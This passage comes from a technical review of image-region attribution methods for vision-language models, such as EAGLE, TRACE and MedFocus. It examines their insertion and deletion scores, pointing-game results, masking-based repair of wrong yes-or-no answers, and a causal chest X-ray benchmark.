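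The difference between the insertion and deletion scores gives a partial check on whether greedy search misses better combinations. Under the conditions described for EAGLE, this difference increases with a ranking's average two-sided score, so a method that raises it has found better rankings by the measure greedy search uses.

Starting from TRACE masks increased the difference by 0.022 on the 100 images for CLIP ViT-L/14, by 0.008 and 0.016 on POPE with Qwen and LLaVA, and by 0.019 on RePOPE with LLaVA. It reduced the difference by 0.008 for the ResNet version of CLIP and by 0.005 for ResNet-101 and for RePOPE with Qwen. So in the first four tests, two-sided greedy search missed better rankings for at least some images, and the change of score cannot explain the whole gain. In the other three, TRACE either improved insertion but worsened deletion, or worsened both.

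PhaseWin maximises the same two-sided score as greedy search, so differences between their results don't come from a change of score. On some failed detections, PhaseWin had small insertion gains and higher peaks. Gu and colleagues report that, for MS COCO objects Grounding DINO had missed, the highest score reached by any prefix averaged 0.3289 with PhaseWin and 0.3014 with greedy search over 100 regions. Greedy search stayed ahead on captions.

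### How much comes from the adaptive sampling?

Gu and colleagues tested several alternatives on the 100 images for CLIP ViT-L/14. Starting greedy search from one random mask gave insertion scores between 0.8248 and 0.8268, compared with 0.8386 without a starting mask and 0.8718 with TRACE. Starting from a soft mask converted into a set of regions scored lower still, between 0.8124 and 0.8210. TRACE's improvement therefore depends on which regions come first, because fixing the start of the ranking does not help by itself.

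It is less clear how much the updates between rounds contribute. The experiments varied the number of rounds and the number of masks in each, and the rows below run from the fewest masks to the most, counting repeats:

| Rounds × masks per round | Total masks | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 32 | 0.8456 | 0.1304 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 0.8408 | 0.1380 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 0.8539 | 0.1302 |
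| 3 × 32 | 96 | 0.8632 | 0.1261 |
| 5 × 32 | 160 | 0.8718 | 0.1197 |
| 8 × 32 | 256 | 0.8733 | 0.1167 |
| 5 × 64 | 320 | 0.8734 | 0.1220 |

With a single round, TRACE makes no updates and just picks the best of 32 random masks, yet it beat greedy search on insertion by 0.007. Good starting sets are evidently not rare on these photographs. Five rounds of eight masks did slightly worse than the single round despite testing more masks, perhaps because only two masks per round counted as elite.

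Insertion otherwise improves with the total number of masks, so the table does not separate the effect of better sampling from that of more attempts. It lacks a control with one round of 160 random masks. If that control scored close to 0.87, the cross-entropy updates would be unnecessary at this budget.

Insertion barely improved beyond 160 masks. TRACE may have come close to the best set of eight regions, or the sampling may have settled on a good set that was not the best. The final ranking may also have stopped benefiting from better masks. The number of queries suggests that the release rule keeps only about half of the eight regions on these images, and about three of the ten on POPE, so much of the mask is left out of the fixed part of the ranking.

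### Mask size and repeatability

On the same 100 images, insertion AUC was 0.8683 with four regions, 0.8718 with eight and 0.8612 with sixteen. All the sizes tested beat plain greedy search, so the result does not depend on a careful choice of k. However, the regions changed a great deal. On average, 43% of the top four regions in the eight-region mask were also in the four-region mask, or fewer than two of the four.

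One possible reason is that the best small set is not contained in the best larger one, as in the examples where B and C replace A. Another is that the photograph has many sets of nearly equal value, as Shitole and colleagues' work on classifiers would suggest. A third is that the random search returns different regions each time, even for the same k. Running TRACE repeatedly with one mask size would help separate these explanations. Gu and colleagues describe the variation between runs as small, but they list only one random seed for TRACE and do not compare masks from repeated runs.

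This matters more for a mask than for a score, because two runs could have almost the same insertion AUC but highlight mostly different parts of the image.

The paper also doesn't directly compare sufficiency at equal size, for example between TRACE's eight regions and the first eight in the greedy ranking. The closest figures it gives are the target probabilities once each ranking has revealed 30% of the image. In all four vision-language tests, this probability was higher when the ranking started from TRACE than when it was purely greedy. On RePOPE, it rose from 0.8410 to 0.8742 with LLaVA and from 0.8751 to 0.8830 with Qwen, even though Qwen's total insertion score fell. Greedy search therefore missed sets of that size that were more sufficient. But most of the regions revealed at that point came from the greedy continuation, so these figures are weak evidence of the quality of a small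 TRACE mask by itself.

### The estimated chance of finding a good mask

Gu and colleagues also calculate how likely TRACE is to find a mask with at least 80% of the best possible score for its size. If p_r is the probability that one mask sampled in round r is that good, and each round has 32 masks, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p_1)^32 × (1 − p_2)^32 × … × (1 − p_5)^32.

If 0.5% of masks are good enough and the sampling never improves, the chance of finding one is 55%. If each update multiplies the odds of sampling such a mask by 1.5, the chance rises to 88%. If only 0.2% of masks are good enough, the chance is 27% without the updates and 57% with them.

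The initial share and the factor of 1.5 are both assumptions. The factor is hard to justify because later rounds affect the result only if every earlier round failed to find a good mask. In that case, none of the elite masks from earlier rounds is good, so any improvement in the odds has to come from masks that are only partly right.

A second version of the estimate uses the semantic blocks from the analysis of PhaseWin. It assumes that the regions in the blocks a good mask needs start with 10% of the total sampling weight, divided evenly between the blocks. With the same factor of 1.5, the estimated chance of success is 98.9% for two blocks and 43% for three. TRACE should therefore be much more reliable when the evidence has two parts than when it has several, which agrees with the simple count for random masks.

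TRACE maximises only sufficiency, so the conflict between blocks and the two-sided score does not arise. The estimate still requires that showing another block never lowers the main part of the score. Even when the search succeeds, 80% is a loose standard. If the best eight regions gave a probability of 0.95, a mask that gave 0.76 would count as a success.

### The distance to the best possible set

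Each of these improvements is a lower limit on how far greedy search falls short. The best ranking for CLIP ViT-L/14 must have an average insertion AUC of at least 0.8679, so the greedy result was at least 0.0248 below it. The true gap could be larger, because TRACE followed by greedy search isn't guaranteed to find the best ranking either. The only upper limit is set by the maximum probability of one, which allows a gap of up to 0.157 on that model and up to 0.07 on POPE with Qwen.

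As of October 2026, TRACE appears to be the newest method that searches over sets of regions. Jiao and colleagues still select regions greedily and rely on approximately diminishing returns. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) studies vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering. It favours attribution based on the model's internal computation rather than on the written reasoning alone. Such models would also make it harder to search over masks, because the fixed reasoning text may already contain the answer.

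Researchers could measure the true gap by dividing photographs into few enough regions to test every subset. Twelve regions have 4,096 subsets, and querying them all takes slightly less computation than one greedy ranking of 64 regions. The results would give the sufficiency and necessity of every set, and therefore the best mask of each size. They would also determine the best ordering without further queries, because the best way to reach a set of regions can be computed from the best ways to reach the sets with one region fewer. Comparing the best masks and ordering with those found by greedy search and TRACE on the same twelve regions would show how much each method misses, although finer regions may interact differently.

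## Tests that do not reuse the search's own score, 2025 and 2026

Even the best possible ordering would be best only by the score the search maximises. Testing whether that score reflects what the model relied on requires evidence the search has not used.

### The insertion test repeats measurements from the search

Insertion AUC averages the sufficiency scores of a ranking's prefixes. EAGLE already measures these scores, and the necessity scores used for the deletion curve, as it chooses each region. If the test hides regions in the same way as the search, both curves could therefore be computed from the search's records without running the model again. LLaVA-CAM ranks regions without running the model on any masked image, so comparing the two methods by these curves inherently favours EAGLE.

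Gu and colleagues defend the insertion and deletion curves by arguing that a plausible heatmap is not enough, and that faithfulness has to be tested by changing the image and measuring how the model responds. Insertion and deletion both do this. If the model gives "carriage" a probability of 0.9 from six regions alone, that result holds for the model regardless of how the search found those regions.

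The search's own score can show that the selected regions are enough for one model, one masking baseline and one division of the image, but not that the model used them when the whole photograph was visible. The score may also be high because masking produced an odd image that happens to suit the word. One check that takes little computation is to score the finished ranking under conditions the search never used, such as a blurred baseline or superpixels with different boundaries. Regions that hold real evidence should keep most of their lead over other regions.

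### Pointing at the named object

The *pointing game* is the test that Visual Precision Search faced on detected objects: a method scores a hit if the highest point of its heatmap lies inside the human-drawn box. Chen and colleagues ran it on object words in MS COCO captions, with these hit rates:

| Model | EAGLE | iGOS++ | TAM | LLaVA-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.8052 | 0.6623 | 0.1818 | 0.2468 |
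| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.8104 | 0.5822 | 0.5294 | 0.1045 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.7785 | 0.6734 | 0.5369 | 0.2176 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.8052 | 0.5775 | 0.5775 | 0.3201 |

EAGLE leads on every model. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it beats iGOS++, the strongest competitor, by 0.11 and TAM, the activation-based method, by 0.24. A stricter version of the test requires the point to lie inside the object's outline. On the same model, EAGLE then scores 0.7383, iGOS++ 0.5959 and TAM 0.4060. EAGLE's score drops the least, possibly because superpixels tend to follow the edges of objects.

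The samples may be small. All the LLaVA-1.5 scores are multiples of 1/77, allowing for rounding, which suggests the test on that model covered 77 words. EAGLE would then have hit 62 of them and iGOS++ 51.

The pointing game also tests only the first greedy step of EAGLE's search, because the heatmap always peaks at the first region selected. That step takes 128 of the 4,160 queries. Reordering the other 63 regions would not change the hit rate, so the hit rate provides no evidence about combinations of regions.

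Hitting the named object is also a better sign of plausibility than of faithfulness. A faithful heatmap may highlight an object's surroundings, like the road that helped a classifier recognise a car, and count as a miss. An object detector that looked for boats would score very well without running the vision-language model. The two kinds of test disagreed on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where TAM did better than iGOS++ on both insertion and deletion but was well behind at pointing.

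A very low hit rate still suggests that an explanation method may be unfaithful, because a model that correctly names an object has usually used some part of it. LLaVA-CAM pointed at the object about a fifth of the time on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and its insertion and deletion scores for captions were also close to chance.

### Correcting wrong yes-or-no answers

If a method has found the image regions that caused a mistake, hiding them should correct the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on the RePOPE object questions that the model had answered wrongly. They ran EAGLE's search with the correct answer as the target, so if the model had wrongly answered "Yes", the target was "No". They then hid the regions that EAGLE identified as responsible for the error, a few at a time, until the model's written answer changed.

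One measure was the average share of regions that had to be hidden to correct an error, called the average minimal correction region. The other was the share of errors corrected by hiding at most 10% of the regions. On each of three models, EAGLE's average minimal correction region was 73% to 83% smaller than the strongest baseline's, and its share of errors corrected was slightly more than double. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly reported a snowboard, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 had missed a spoon partly covered by a fork, and recognised it once the head of the fork was hidden.

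Gu and colleagues set TRACE a harder test than hiding regions until the answer changes. They apply one mask that leaves ten regions visible and count a repair if the model then answers correctly. For LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++, they try prefixes of different lengths and count a repair if any of them produces a correct answer.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM, any prefix | 188 of 270 (69.6%) | 205 of 300 (68.3%) |
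| iGOS++, any prefix | 196 of 270 (72.6%) | 211 of 300 (70.3%) |
| CoPAIR, one mask | 228 of 270 (84.4%) | 248 of 300 (82.7%) |
| TRACE, one mask | 255 of 270 (94.4%) | 288 of 300 (96.0%) |

These rates are high, but the repair test is closer to the search's own score than it looks. TRACE tries up to 160 masks and keeps the one that gives the highest probability to the correct first word, "Yes" or "No". The test then checks whether the model gives that answer. A successful repair may therefore show only that at least one of the masks flips the answer, which is a weak finding when there are only two possible answers.

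The baseline results suggest that these answers are fairly easy to flip. On RePOPE, LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++ did about as well as a random ranking. Their insertion scores were below their deletion scores in three of the four comparisons and only 0.007 above in the fourth. Yet for 68% to 73% of the errors, some prefix of their rankings corrected the answer.

Trying many masks could account for much of the rest. If one in fifty ten-region masks produced the correct answer, 160 random masks would include at least one such mask 96% of the time, which is the rate TRACE achieved on LLaVA-1.5. The match may be a coincidence, since the true proportion probably varies a great deal between questions, but the calculation shows that a search can usually succeed even when each mask has only a small chance of producing the correct answer.

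Wrong "Yes" answers are probably easier to correct than wrong "No" answers. A mask that hides 54 of 64 regions can make "No" the natural answer because it removes most of the picture. When the correct answer is "Yes", the mask has to leave enough of the object visible. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would show how much of the repair rate comes from hiding parts of the picture.

The most informative control would run TRACE on questions that the model already answers correctly, with the wrong answer as the target and the same mask size and number of attempts. If TRACE turned right answers into wrong ones about 95% of the time, the repair rate would mostly measure how easily masking changes the model's answer. If it rarely succeeded, the repairs would be good evidence that the image supports the correct answer in a way that it does not support the wrong one. A second control, the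 best of 160 random masks, would show how much the adaptive search contributes. The main repair results compare TRACE with the three methods in the table, so they do not settle either question.

Even a convincing result would be more relevant to diagnosing errors than to repairing them in everyday use, because the search requires the correct answer. Chen and colleagues likewise assume that someone has already identified the hallucination.

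### What the model makes of a masked image

Another problem is that the mask itself can appear in the model's answer, as it did in one of EAGLE's repairs. When asked whether a photograph contained a truck, Qwen2.5-VL 7B wrongly answered that the only vehicle was a red bus in the distance. After the masking, it answered that there was a truck, partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo."

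The model had treated the mask as an object in the scene. Masking may have removed something that distracted the model from the truck, as the method intends, or the large black shape on the road may have suggested that something was behind it. The answer would change in the same way in either case.

This illustrates the objection that masked images are unlike the photographs a model was trained on. The objection applies most strongly to sufficiency tests, because when only ten of 64 regions are visible, the baseline covers about five-sixths of the image.

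An alternative is to fill the hidden area with realistic content. This requires a reliable way to locate the evidence and an image editor that can remove it without leaving traces.

### A causal test on chest X-rays

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built such a test from three public collections of chest X-rays with expert-annotated boxes around medical findings. They turned each finding into a question, "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?", and put the questions to six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families. A question entered the benchmark for a particular model only if it passed three checks:

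1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when RadEdit, an image-editing model, redrew the area inside the boxes without the finding.
3. The answer stayed the same when RadEdit redrew everything outside the boxes, once without the finding and once without any abnormality.

The second check measures necessity. The third resembles a sufficiency test but uses realistic tissue instead of black pixels. The benchmark, MedGround-Bench, contains 1,880 model-question pairs for direct yes-or-no answers and 2,060 for answers with step-by-step reasoning.

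Only 3.5% to 34% of correct answers passed the checks, depending on the model and the collection. Every question concerns a finding that is present, so a model could do well by tending to say "yes". The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 85% of the direct questions from one collection correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed all three checks. Some failures may come from imperfect edits, and others from the model using real evidence outside the boxes. Either way, a box around the right finding is not enough to show what a model relied on, which supports the objection to the pointing game.

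Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing attribution methods. Three use attention, four use gradients, and two prompt the model to name or locate the evidence. The other two are Occlusion, which slides a black patch across the image, and RISE. None of them searches for combinations of regions, so the results do not show how EAGLE, PhaseWin or TRACE would perform.

The main measure was overlap between the explanation and the boxes, defined as for Visual Precision Search. These are the percentages for direct answers, for five of the methods and for MedFocus, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose:

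| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the existing methods reliably identifies the evidence. Gradient-weighted attention covered essentially all of the annotated area in every collection, but most of what it highlighted lay outside the boxes, so it had evidently marked nearly the whole image. It still beat every other existing method on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR.

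Overlap therefore penalises small explanations when the boxes are large. The ImaGenome boxes cover about 39% of the image on average. Suppose a search found six of 64 equal regions, all inside a box of that size, and those six were enough for the answer. Its overlap would be only 24%, even though every region was correct. Precision, the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the boxes, is a fairer measure for a minimal explanation. By precision, Occlusion is close to MedFocus on ImaGenome (60% against 65%) and ahead on the other two collections.

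Converting heatmaps to boxes also put the existing methods at a disadvantage, because the conversion kept only the top 10% of each heatmap's non-zero values. When Xiong and colleagues used separate questions to choose the best threshold for each method and model, average overlap rose from 20.4% to 25.8% for Occlusion and from 13.2% to 26.4% for Integrated Gradients. Even with this tuning, the methods did no better than marking nearly the whole image, which averages about 26%. MedFocus averaged 37.9%. RISE was at a further disadvantage because it used only 64 masks per image, compared with thousands in its original experiments.

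### Searching among anatomical regions

MedFocus is the closest of the tested methods to a subset search. It locates 11 parts of the chest, such as each lung and the outline of the heart, and blacks out a box around each one in turn. It also blacks out four pairs, such as both lungs together. For each masking, it holds the original answer fixed and adds up the drops in the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, then returns the region or pair with the largest total. If no masking lowers the answer's probability by more than about a quarter, it returns the whole image. This is a necessity search over 15 candidates, and unlike greedy search, it never builds a larger set step by step.

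Testing pairs helps when the evidence is redundant, as it can be when both lungs show a finding. On ImaGenome questions with annotations in both lungs, MedFocus marked both lungs 88% of the time and Occlusion did so 37% of the time. Part of this gap is again due to the size of the explanations, since an explanation had to cover at least a quarter of each lung to count.

MedFocus's large lead on ImaGenome can also be explained more simply by its 11 candidate regions, which come from ImaGenome itself. The dataset's annotations refer to the same anatomical regions, so MedFocus's boxes resemble the reference boxes before it has run the model. This favours MedFocus even though the benchmark does not use its search score. On VinDR-CXR, where the boxes cover only about 8% of the image, MedFocus led Occlusion by just 1.3 points.

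### Black boxes compared with realistic edits

Xiong and colleagues also ran MedFocus with RadEdit's realistic edits in place of black boxes. Black boxes located the evidence better, with an average overlap of 37.9% against 32.3%, even though RadEdit had also produced the edits that defined the benchmark, which should have helped the realistic version. The gain came almost entirely from covering more of the annotated area, as precision was about the same. If artefacts from masking dominated the model's response, black boxes should have done worse.

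Another experiment compared the region MedFocus selected with a box of the same size elsewhere in the image. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 when the selected region was blacked out and 0.57 when the other box was. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from losing particular evidence, not from masking itself. However, some difference was inevitable because MedFocus selects whichever region lowers the probability most.

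The result for the other box is also less reassuring than the comparison suggests, because this supposedly irrelevant black box often undid an answer that the model had originally preferred. The median probability was 0.70, so for the average to be 0.57, the lower half of the cases must have averaged 0.44 or less. Some of these boxes may have covered real evidence, because reflecting a box over one lung through the centre of the image puts it largely over the other lung. Lost evidence is a less likely cause where the box lay outside the annotated area, since realistic edits to that area had not changed the answer.

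Black masking thus seems good enough to locate large regions on chest X-rays, though it has side effects. The experiment hid one or two parts of an otherwise complete image, so it supports tests of necessity more than tests of sufficiency, which hide nearly everything. X-rays also contain dark areas naturally, so black boxes may look stranger in a colour photograph.

### Independent checks

Hua Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering in Beijing is an author of every main search paper from SMDL-Attribution to TRACE, and Ruoyu Chen is an author of all except TRACE. Two of these papers report similar insertion scores for plain greedy search, 0.648 and 0.641, on captions from Qwen2.5-VL 3B. But agreement between papers with shared authors does not rule out an error in shared code or a choice of test that suits the method.

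Evaluations by different groups sometimes disagree, as they did for iGOS++ on MMVP, so an independent test of the searches would be more useful than another comparison by their developers. Xiong and colleagues, at the University of Virginia and the US National Institutes of Health, are outside the group that developed the searches, but their experiments do not include them.

MedGround-Bench would be a practical place to run these tests. At EAGLE's speed of about seven minutes per explanation, the 1,880 direct-answer cases would take around nine and a half days on one graphics card. TRACE, at about 20 seconds per mask, would take around ten hours. Such a test should report precision as well as overlap and include random masks of the same size. It would cover only questions the models answer correctly, so the repair claims would still need the reversed search as a control.
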